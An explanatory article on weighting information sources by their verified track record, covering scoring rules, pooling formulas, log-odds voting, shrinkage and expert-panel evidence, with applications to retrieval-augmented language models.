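# Weighting information sources by verified track record in AI reasoning

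## What does it mean to weight a source by its track record?

Track-record weighting combines information from several sources, giving more weight to those that were right more often in the past. Suppose someone asks a language model what year a certain bridge opened, and the model finds three web pages. A transport archive gives 1931, while a travel blog and a business directory both give 1933. Someone has previously checked 100 dates from each site against official documents, and the archive had 90 right, while the blog and the directory had 60 each. Counting pages favors 1933, but weighting the sites by their accuracy favors 1931. Assume that the sites make mistakes independently, and that the two years are the only candidates and were equally likely at the outset. The chance that the archive is right and the other two are wrong is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the chance that the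 archive is wrong and the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that 1931 is correct is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%.

Forecasting researchers have long debated when weighting forecasters by track record is better than weighting them equally. A similar problem now arises for language models whenever their sources disagree.

### Terms

A source is anything that supplies a claim or a forecast: a person, a website, a document, a software tool, another model, or a remembered text of known origin. A claim states that something is true, while a forecast is a statement about something not yet known, often with a probability attached. How finely to divide sources is a choice. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) allows a source to be anything from a single social-media account to a whole news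 website. The choice matters because a site that is reliable on bridges may be unreliable on medicine, and a single record for the whole site hides this difference.

A source's track record is its past claims or forecasts, together with what turned out to be true. The record is verified when someone has scored it against outcomes or answers that do not come from the sources being tested. Reliability is the probability that a source is right on a given kind of question or, for numerical estimates, how small its errors tend to be. Reliability cannot be observed directly, so the archive's 90 out of 100 is an estimate of its reliability on dates.

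Track-record weighting, which forecasters call performance weighting, gives sources different weights according to their past accuracy. A simple average, or equal weighting, gives every source the same weight. For questions with a few distinct answers, the equivalent of a simple average is a majority vote. The simple average is a strong alternative to track-record weighting because errors partly cancel when they are independent and similar in size, and it doesn't require knowing how accurate each source has been.

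### Scoring forecasts

Right-or-wrong counts work for dates. Probabilities need another measure, and the usual one goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that people had disputed how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the coding: an event that happened counts as 1 and an event that did not counts as 0. For $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with outcomes $o_i$,

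$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better and 0 is perfect. (Some writers flip the scale. Huang, in *Track Records*, subtracts the squared error from 1, so that higher is better.) Take three people who forecast rain for the same ten days, eight of which turn out wet:

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given for the 8 wet days | Chance of rain given for the 2 dry days | Brier score |
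|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An event forecast with probability p should on average "occur with the same frequency p", according to the verification guide of ECMWF, the European weather centre. Ana is perfectly calibrated over these ten days, and Ben is overconfident. Cleo is slightly underconfident, since it rained every time she gave 90%, but she has by far the best score because she could tell the wet days from the dry ones. ECMWF's guide calls this ability resolution and treats it separately from calibration, which it calls "reliability". Reliability in this sense is narrower than the probability of being right.

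### Two ways to average probabilities

Once several sources have given probabilities for the same event, someone has to merge them. The linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

The log-odds pool first turns each probability into odds, $p/(1-p)$, takes the logarithm, averages those, and converts the result back:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} .$$

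The linear and log-odds pools can give very different results. If one source gives 1% and another 50%, equal weights produce 25.5% in the linear pool and about 9% in the log-odds pool. Giving the 1% source three times the weight of the other lowers the results to about 13% and 3%. If the weights stay equal but the low forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool barely changes, to 25%, while the log-odds pool falls to about 1%. A source that states extreme probabilities therefore strongly influences the log-odds pool, which is useful if its track record justifies that confidence but dangerous otherwise. A single forecast of exactly 0 forces the whole result to 0.

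The linear and log-odds pools are both standard. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* derives the linear pool and the log-linear pool, which is the same as the log-odds pool for yes-or-no questions. Each is the best possible compromise under a measure of distance between probability distributions, and which pool is best depends on the direction of measurement, so theory alone doesn't favor either. *Aggregating forecasts*, a review of the methods, describes one dataset on which a variant of the log-odds pool had a better Brier score than the mean or the median. The variant pushes the averaged odds further from even by a factor fitted to the data, somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9. This is modest evidence for the plain log-odds pool, because it comes from one dataset and the variant used a fitted factor.

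### Three grounds for trust

A verified record is only one reason to believe a source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two specialists who contradict each other: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. He thought that track records might be the best of these. Although a layperson may be unable to check a specialist's answers when they are given, Goldman argued that many become easy to check later. In 2000 only an astronomer could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Somebody who keeps getting such things right must have knowledge that others lack. Goldman conceded that laypeople often cannot use this method, as when a juror has no opportunity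 to look up the past performance of rival expert witnesses.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this kind of trust outcome-based and raise the philosophical worry that it treats the final outcome as certain. For example, we can measure the accuracy of a pregnancy test only by treating something else, such as a later birth, as beyond doubt. For practical purposes, they accept the distinction between a test of unknown quality and an outcome that is known by ordinary standards. In the bridge example, the official documents serve as the outcome, so any errors in them carry over into the archive's track record.

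Weighting a source by its reputation is different from weighting it by its track record, and on the web reputation often amounts to popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google project, estimated the probability that a fact stated on a website is correct, for millions of sites, and compared the results with PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the network of links. Across 2,000 randomly chosen sites, the two measures were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. The researchers also inspected 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy scores are estimates, but the inspection by hand suggests that popularity misses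 many good sources.

Expert ratings of websites fall between reputation and a verified record. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) took reliability scores for 132 news sites from a composite of existing rating schemes, which largely agreed with one another. They chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability with three levels of popularity, so unreliable sites with large audiences are not hard to find. The scores are considered judgements about each outlet rather than counts of how many of its claims on the test questions were true.

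The remaining way to judge a source is by whether it agrees with what one already believes. This can be reasonable, even though it sounds like prejudice. A stranger's claim that the Earth is flat is better evidence that the stranger is unreliable than that the Earth is flat. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* shows that a reader who follows the rules of probability, but is unsure how good a news outlet is, will rate it higher when its reports match the reader's expectations. Readers often have little else to go on, because many news stories never turn out conclusively true or false, as Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* notes in an article on this research.

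*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources by comparing reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly take to be unbiased. Small biases can then lead to a lot of misplaced trust. Suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect source will then correlate with that reasoning at only 0.1. A worthless source that shares the person's slant might correlate with it at 0.05, and the person will conclude that it is half as accurate as a perfect one. The weaker the person's reasoning, the less bias is needed to make a worthless source look accurate.

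Von Sydow and colleagues describe simulations that support the same conclusion. When sources were clearly better than chance, agents who adjusted their trust according to agreement did slightly worse than agents who never adjusted it. Agents who started with some correct knowledge gained a little from adjusting. Agreement can therefore be a useful basis for trust, but its value depends on already knowing something about the subject.

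### How a language model meets sources

Web pages mostly reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. In the standard design, according to Hwang and colleagues, the software ranks documents by their similarity to the question and passes on the top few. It ignores where they came from, so anyone who writes a false page that closely matches a likely question has a good chance of getting it into the model's input.

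A model can also receive information from sources such as a database or another model. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, store notes from earlier work and consult them later, so they can repeat a wrong claim weeks after the original page has gone. Models also draw on what they absorbed in training, when their developers adjusted their internal parameters to predict vast quantities of text. This knowledge usually carries no record of its source, so a model that "remembers" 1933 may be unable to tell that the date came from the blog.

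A knowledge conflict is a clash between a model's remembered information and the information it retrieves. To create such conflicts, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked a model a numerical question and told it that a named news site gave a different figure. They then measured how far the answer moved. Source discernment is how much more a model changes its answer for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The 13 models in the study were close to chance on this measure.

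### Where a weight can act

A system can first apply source weights when it chooses which documents to give the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a deliberately simple rule, which multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a number for its source. If the blog page matches the bridge question at 0.90 and the archive page at 0.80, the blog comes first on similarity alone. With weights of 0.6 for the blog and 0.9 for the archive, the archive leads by 0.72 to 0.54. Hwang and colleagues instead check sources from most to least reliable and stop once they have found a set number with something relevant. The model never receives the documents filtered out at this stage, so it cannot correct a bad weight.

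Another option is to leave the documents unchanged and tell the model how reliable each source is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) does this in one sentence, telling the model that independent checks found a source's earlier forecasts accurate 95% or 55% of the time. However, a model may not use this figure properly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) presents four-option questions along with a tip from a predictor described as right 25% of the time. That is no better than chance, so the tip deserves no weight, but both models tested moved towards it anyway. One can also ask the model to judge for itself which sources to trust. In a small trial for *ConflictScore* (2026), a model first assessed the trustworthiness of the documents and then rewrote its answers, but its score on a truthfulness test barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19.

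Engineers with access to a model's internals can weight particular documents more directly, without depending on the model following a written instruction. They can turn up or down the model's attention to those documents. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next word.

Voting uses a rule, rather than the model, to choose the final answer. Hwang and colleagues have the model answer the question separately for each source, using only that source's documents. They group answers that mean the same thing, add up the weights in each group and choose the group with the largest total. With equal weights, this is an ordinary majority vote. With unequal weights, the result depends heavily on the formula that turns a track record into a weight. If the accuracies from the bridge example were used as weights, 1933 would win by 1.2 to 0.9, although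 1931 is much more likely to be correct.

Stored notes can carry weights too. *CALM* (2026), a system that manages an agent's memory, uses weights set by hand for each type of source, not based on a track record. The system performed best with these weights but remained effective when all sources were weighted equally, and its designers attribute most of the benefit to other parts. Finally, during training, developers can reward answers that follow the better source or mark training texts with their origin.

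### Where the analogy with forecasters is uncertain

Most of what researchers know about track-record weighting comes from studying people who gave probabilities for the same list of questions and were later scored. Websites rarely answer the same questions as each other with probabilities that can be scored.

Track records are hard to compare partly because sources answer different questions. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples. In the rain example, Ana scored 0.16 by giving the same well-calibrated 80% every day. A forecaster in a desert where it rains on 5% of days can give 5% every day and get a better score, about 0.05, with no more insight than Ana. Similarly, Huang notes that the best scientists may have worse records than their lesser colleagues because they take on only the hardest problems, and that experts may voice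 their controversial opinions and leave the safe ones unsaid. An archive of bridge dates and a breaking-news site answer questions that differ at least as much.

Web pages also seldom give probabilities. The blog says "1933" without indicating whether its author looked the date up or guessed. Treating each flat claim as a forecast of 100% reduces the Brier score to the share of claims that are wrong. But calibration can then be checked only at 100%, and methods that pool probabilities have no real ones to combine.

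Most sites also have no score. Hwang and colleagues describe manual fact-checking as costly and laborious, and automatic checking often has too few facts to work with. Dong and colleagues extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, but 74% of the web addresses yielded fewer than five each, and a large reference database could confirm or refute only about a quarter of the facts. They partly made up for the shortage by merging pages from the same site. They also had to separate a site's errors from the far more common errors made by their own software, because otherwise a site could get a bad record when the software misread it.

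Copying may be the most awkward difference. Goldman gives the example of a rumour, where hearing it from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same place. The more sources tend to be wrong together, which is called error correlation, the less each additional one is worth. Human forecasters have this problem too. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* points out that when judges rely on shared information, a simple average overemphasises the shared part. On the web, though, whole sites consist of text taken from elsewhere, and Dong and colleagues left detecting copying across billions of pages as an unsolved problem. Language models are vulnerable to copying. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reviews a finding that paraphrased documents on one side of a question can outweigh distinct evidence on the other. If the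 directory took its date for the bridge from the blog, the two pages count as one source, and the probability of 1931 rises from 80% to about 86%. Even a carefully checked track record for each site would not by itself reveal the copying.

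## How is a track record turned into a weight?

Weighting the three websites by their raw accuracies gave the wrong year for the bridge, so calculating weights takes the right formula as well as a good record. The right formula depends on what the sources supply, such as numbers, probabilities or claims with no probability attached, and on how their errors are related.

### Numerical estimates

Suppose two sources give the length of the bridge. An engineering survey is typically off by 2 metres and a guidebook by 4, and neither leans high or low. Inverse-variance weighting compares them by variance, the average squared error, which is 4 for the survey and 16 for the guidebook. Each source gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance:

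$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

The survey therefore gets a weight of 0.8 and the guidebook 0.2. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the combined estimate is typically off by about 1.8 metres, which is better than either source alone. A simple average is typically off by about 2.2 metres, which is worse than the survey alone. Under these conditions, no other weights that add up to 1 give a smaller expected squared error than 0.8 and 0.2.

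The variances have to come from past errors. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the usual method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. This method adds up each source's squared errors over a recent period and uses the inverse of the total as the weight. Stock and Watson later raised the average squared error to a power $k$ before inverting it. With $k=0$ every source gets the same weight, $k=1$ gives the weights above, and $k=2$ raises the survey's weight to 0.94. Increasing $k$ from 0 therefore moves the result from a simple average towards relying on the best source alone.

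Squared errors mix random mistakes with constant bias. A guidebook that always adds exactly 4 metres has the same average squared error as the one above, but anyone who noticed the pattern could subtract 4 and get the true length. It therefore makes sense to correct for bias before computing weights.

Bates and Granger also worked out weights for sources whose errors are related. If two sources have an error correlation of $\rho$, the best weight for source 1 is

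$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

and source 2 gets the rest. For the survey and the guidebook this gives:

| Error correlation | Survey's weight | Guidebook's weight | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 m |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.8 m |

The guidebook's weight is negative because, at a correlation of 0.8, the two sources tend to err in the same direction and the guidebook errs by more. If the survey gives 500 metres and the guidebook 506, both are probably too high, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much. The weighted estimate is 498 metres, below both.

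With more than two sources, the weights come from the error covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This is a square table with each source's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

If all the covariances are zero, this reduces to inverse-variance weighting. Otherwise the weights are hard to estimate, because even ten sources require 55 variances and covariances. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, warn that when correlations are high, tiny changes in them can change the weights greatly. In the bridge example, estimating the correlation at 0.9 instead of 0.8 moves the guidebook's weight from −0.33 to −0.57.

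Several methods limit the effect of extreme weights. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlations and using only the variances. Clemen and Winkler tried moving any combined forecast that fell outside the range of the individual forecasts to the nearest individual forecast. Their more principled method starts by assuming that all the forecasters are equally good and equally correlated, then updates the covariance matrix with the data. The analyst decides how many past observations the assumption counts as. A larger number keeps the weights closer to equal, so the method is a form of shrinkage.

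Correlation matters even when it leaves the weights alone. Two equally accurate sources get a weight of one half each whatever their covariance, as *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, points out. But Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the formula for $J$ equally accurate sources whose errors all have correlation $\rho$ with one another:

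$$n = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 2. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found similar correlations between pairs of language models, from 0.37 to 0.71, on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. By the formula, ten such models would be worth about 1.4 to 2.3 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is meant for numerical errors and these answers are either right or wrong.

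### Yes-or-no claims

The claim "the bridge opened in 1931" reduces the three websites' disagreement to a yes-or-no question. The archive (reliability 0.9) supports the claim, and the blog and the directory (0.6 each) contradict it.

A source with reliability $r$ is $r/(1-r)$ times as likely to give an answer when it is true as when it is false. The archive's yes therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the odds start out even and the errors are independent, the final odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which matches the earlier probability of 0.80. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the result is a weighted vote with weights

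$$w_i = \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

With natural logarithms, the archive's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so "yes" wins by 2.20 to 0.81. Outvoting the archive would take six independent sources with the blog's weight.

A source with a reliability of 0.5 gets no weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because when a source is usually wrong about yes-or-no questions, its answer is evidence for the opposite one. The starting odds count as one more vote in the sum. If other knowledge had made 1931 only 20% likely at first, the same three answers would bring it to exactly 50%.

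*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) sets out the theorem behind this rule. When the starting odds are even and errors are independent, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. In its example, five people have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best people alone is right 90% of the time, a majority vote 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two best people when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

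Many different sets of weights produce the same verdicts, so rough weights are often good enough for someone who only needs a verdict. Stating a probability requires more accurate weights, because every change in a weight changes the result. If the sources are independent, each weight depends only on that source's own reliability, so a system can calculate it once and reuse it with any combination of other sources.

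Equal voting is sometimes the best rule too. According to *Are two better than one*, majority voting in a group of three beats following the best member if the weights of any two members add up to more than the third's. A small change in reliability can change which rule is best. In Shapley and Grofman's example, a group with reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 should follow its best member, but if the 0.55 rises to 0.65, the group should take a majority vote.

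The same logic extends to questions with $K$ possible answers. If a source's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, its vote multiplies the odds of its chosen answer against any other by $r(K-1)/(1-r)$. With four options, a source with reliability 0.6 now multiplies the odds by 4.5, because two such sources would rarely make the same mistake by accident. A source that is right 25% of the time multiplies the odds by 1, so its vote changes nothing.

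Language models often violate the assumption that mistakes are evenly spread. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Agreement among such models is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

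### Copies and short records

If the directory copied from the blog, the two count as one source, and the odds of yes are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, which is the probability of 0.86 mentioned earlier. If there is only a 50% chance that it copied, the probability of yes is about 0.84.

Shapley and Grofman generalise this treatment. They divide voters into blocs so that errors may be related within a bloc but are independent between blocs. They find the best rule for each bloc, work out how reliable the bloc is under that rule, and give the bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one voter. This is still a good approximation when the blocs are only slightly related.

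Weighted voting cannot handle some kinds of dependence between sources. In another of their examples, exactly one of three voters is always wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The group does best by following a two-to-one majority and rejecting a unanimous vote, which no set of weights can do. The case is artificial, but it shows that knowing how reliable each source is isn't enough to determine how to combine dependent sources.

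Short records cause a different problem. Suppose someone had checked only ten of the archive's dates and found nine right. The observed accuracy is still 0.9, but a mediocre source can manage nine out of ten by luck. Shrinkage allows for this by starting from a guess about sources of this type. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior acts like $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones seen in advance, so after $k$ right answers in $n$ checks the estimate is

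$$\hat r = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

With a Beta(6,4) prior, under which a typical source is right 60% of the time, the archive's estimated reliability is (6 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 0.75. A yes from the archive now multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9. The final odds are 3/2.25, or 4 to 3, so the probability of yes falls from 0.80 to 0.57. With the original record of 90 out of 100, the same prior would lower the probability only to about 0.75.

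The prior also keeps a source with a short, perfect record from getting an infinite weight. Without it, a source with ten right answers out of ten would have an estimated reliability of 1 and would override any number of other sources. With the Beta(6,4) prior, its estimated reliability is 0.8. But somebody has to choose the prior, and with only ten checks it counts for as much as the data. The records of many similar sources are a better basis for that choice than a guess.

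### Averages and added evidence

Inverse-variance weights add up to 1, so they produce an average. Log-odds weights don't have to add up to 1. The difference matters most when sources agree, because with log-odds weights each agreeing source pushes the probability further.

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) describes two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results should be more confident than that, but every weighted average of 90% and 90% is 90%. Suppose 80% of such patients are healthy and the two tests provide independent evidence. The odds that the patient is healthy are then 4 to 1 before the tests, and each result multiplies them by 2.25, so the two together bring them to about 20 to 1, or 95%.

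If both doctors had read the same scan, the right combined forecast would be 90%. Neither doctor's track record alone can show whether they did, so whoever combines their forecasts also needs to know where their information came from.

### Scoring experts who give ranges

Experts asked about an uncertain quantity often give a range instead of a single number. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, turns the quality of those ranges into weights. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, describes the procedure. Analysts usually ask each expert 10 to 15 calibration questions from the expert's field. The analysts can obtain the answers, but the expert doesn't know them. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

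The three numbers cut the scale into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p_k$, and let $s_k$ be the shares in which the true values actually fell over $N$ questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right),$$

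where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question the analyst sets a plausible range, from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' numbers and the truth, plus 10% on each side. If interval $k$ covers a share $r_{ik}$ of the plausible range on question $i$, the score is

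$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}.$$

The information score $I$ rises as an expert concentrates probability on a narrower range of values. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$ if the calibration score $C$ reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. A linear pool then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions.

For example, suppose Dora and Emil answer the same ten questions, each with a plausible range of 0 to 100. Dora always gives 30, 50 and 70, and five of the true values fall between 30 and 50 and the other five between 50 and 70. Emil always gives 45, 50 and 55, and six of the true values fall outside his range, three below 45 and three above 55.

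| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Emil | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |

Emil's ranges are much more informative, but Dora gets almost 100 times his weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ far less, so narrow ranges cannot make up for often being wrong. The classical model deliberately measures calibration and information separately. According to *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, published in Resources, the classical model's proponents object to the Brier score because it mixes the two.

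*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains that analysts choose the cut-off by scoring the combined forecast on the calibration questions, as if it were one more expert, and picking the value that gives it the highest score. Using the same questions to set the weights and judge the result makes the result look better than it is. The weights also depend on the exact calibration scores, not just their order, and the standard formula treats the questions as independent. Ten questions about the same storm are not independent, so the paper proposes a correction for such cases.

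### Contribution to the group

The rules so far mostly start from how well each source did by itself. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, instead measure each person's contribution by how much worse the crowd's average forecast would have scored on past events without that person. They drop everyone whose contribution is not positive and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

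In their example, nine people give an event a 20% chance, a tenth person gives it 70%, and it happens. The tenth person raises the average forecast from 20% to 25%, which improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.56. The 70% forecast was only moderately accurate, but it earns credit because the others were much further off.

Ranking forecasters by contribution can therefore give a different order from ranking them by accuracy when their errors are correlated. For example, three forecasters who think alike might each give 90% for eight events and 10% for two others, while a fourth gives 50% for the eight and 90% for the two. All ten events then happen.

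| Who is included | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|
| One of the three alike | 0.170 |
| The loner | 0.202 |
| All four | 0.130 |
| All four minus the loner | 0.170 |
| All four minus one of the three alike | 0.124 |

The loner is the least accurate of the four but the only one with a positive contribution. Removing any one of the others improves the average, because the remaining two supply the same information and the loner's view gets more weight.

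In this example, the rule would drop all three at once, even though each is dispensable only while the other two remain. That would leave only the fourth, whose score of 0.202 is far worse than that of the simple average of all four. A large and varied crowd makes this less likely. On the web, several sites may carry the same text, so merging the copies before measuring contributions would be safer.

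### Regression and stacking

Regression finds weights by asking which combination of past forecasts would have matched the outcomes best. If $f_{it}$ is source $i$'s forecast for question $t$ and $y_t$ is the outcome, the model is

$$y_t = w_0 + \sum_i w_i f_{it} + \text{error}.$$

This gives the same weights as Bates and Granger's covariance formula if the constant $w_0$ is zero and the weights must add up to 1, according to Wang and colleagues. A free constant can absorb a bias that all the forecasts share. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025), making the weights add up to 1 keeps the combination unbiased if every source is unbiased. Ruling out negative weights assumes that every source has something useful to add. Each restriction makes the combination fit past data less closely but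 guards against extreme weights.

Stacking is a way to weight sources that are statistical models. It fits the weights to each model's predictions for cases left out of its training. If it used the training cases instead, a model that had memorised them would look perfect and get most of the weight.

Language models raise the same problem when they "forecast" events they have already read about. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probabilities from 15 models on questions from a prediction market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on 44% of those settled afterwards. A record built on the earlier questions would greatly overstate its forecasting skill.

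Douven also fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the models' forecasts into a probability. The size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.08) and a stronger correlation with the independence of its errors (0.48). Nine of the 15 weights were negative. These results fit the idea that a regression weights models more by their contribution than by their accuracy, although a correlation of 0.48 among only 15 models could be chance. The regression's Brier score on new questions was 0.241, better than the simple average's 0.313. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

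### Choosing a few top performers

A simpler but coarser option is to average the best few sources equally and give the rest no weight. Resources reports that the Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year US government forecasting tournament, drew its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of a pool of more than 3,000 people.

Selecting sources takes much less information than setting exact weights, because it only requires deciding whether to include each source, and it can still capture most of the benefit. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, a majority vote among the two best people and one of the others is right 91.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% for all five voting equally and 92.7% for the best possible weights. Budescu and Chen attribute about 60% of their method's improvement to picking the positive contributors and the rest to weighting them unequally.

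The most accurate sources may all make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) therefore selects language models by how much information they provide together, rather than by individual accuracy. Selection can also be combined with shrinkage. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method that first sets some regression weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equal values.

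### What each rule needs to know

Several of these rules require the sources to have answered the same questions, which websites rarely do. A log-odds vote with shrinkage needs only a separate record for each site, so it suits the web best, provided someone has grouped the sites that copy from one another.

| Rule | Type of answer | What it needs to know | Same questions for all sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
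| Simple average or majority vote | Any | Nothing about past accuracy | No |
| Inverse-variance weights | Numbers | Each source's bias and typical squared error | No, if the questions are similarly hard |
| Covariance weights | Numbers | The same, plus the error correlation of every pair | Yes |
| Log-odds vote | Yes-or-no claims | Each source's reliability, the starting odds and who copies whom | No, if the questions are similarly hard |
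| Log-odds vote with Beta shrinkage | Yes-or-no claims | The same, with counts of right and wrong answers and a prior for similar sources | No, if the questions are similarly hard |
| Cooke's classical model | Ranges | Each expert's ranges for calibration questions, and the true values | Yes |
| Contribution weights | Probabilities | Past outcomes, and the group's score with and without each member | They must overlap |
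| Regression or stacking | Numbers or probabilities | Past outcomes and every source's forecasts, made without knowing the outcomes | Yes |
| Top performers, averaged equally | Any | A ranking good enough to find the best few | No, if the questions are similarly hard |

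## When does track-record weighting beat a simple average?

If we knew exactly how accurate every source was, track-record weighting would never do worse than a simple average, because it could always use equal weights. In practice, we estimate the weights from a limited record and apply them to new questions. Whether they beat a simple average depends partly on how much the best possible weights would improve on equal ones, which is often surprisingly little.

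Suppose two sources have independent errors that average out to zero. If one is typically off by twice as much as the other, like the guidebook and the survey, the best possible weights reduce the typical error by 20% compared with a simple average. If it is off by only 20% more, they reduce it by 1.6%, and if it is off by 10% more, by less than half a percent. Small mistakes in the weights can easily add more error than that.

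### Expert panels

Some of the best evidence for weighting comes from panels that used Cooke's classical model, which scores experts on calibration questions. The quantities a panel's client cares about often stay unknown for years, so researchers test the model by cross-validation. They use some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and score the combined forecast on the rest.

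Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared track-record weighting with equal weighting on 33 professional panels held between 2006 and 2015. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, track-record weighting did better in 32 panels. When they set the weights on 80% of each panel's questions and tested them on the other 20%, it did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, track-record weighting would do better in 26 or more panels less than one time in a thousand.

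The overall score here was calibration multiplied by information. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weighted ones but about twice the information. They scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges, even though they were less well calibrated. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence could therefore prefer equal weights.

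Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) ran a similar test on 62 panels, with training sets of many sizes, and also found that weighting did significantly better than a simple average. Clemen (2008) had been more sceptical. He held back one question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck.

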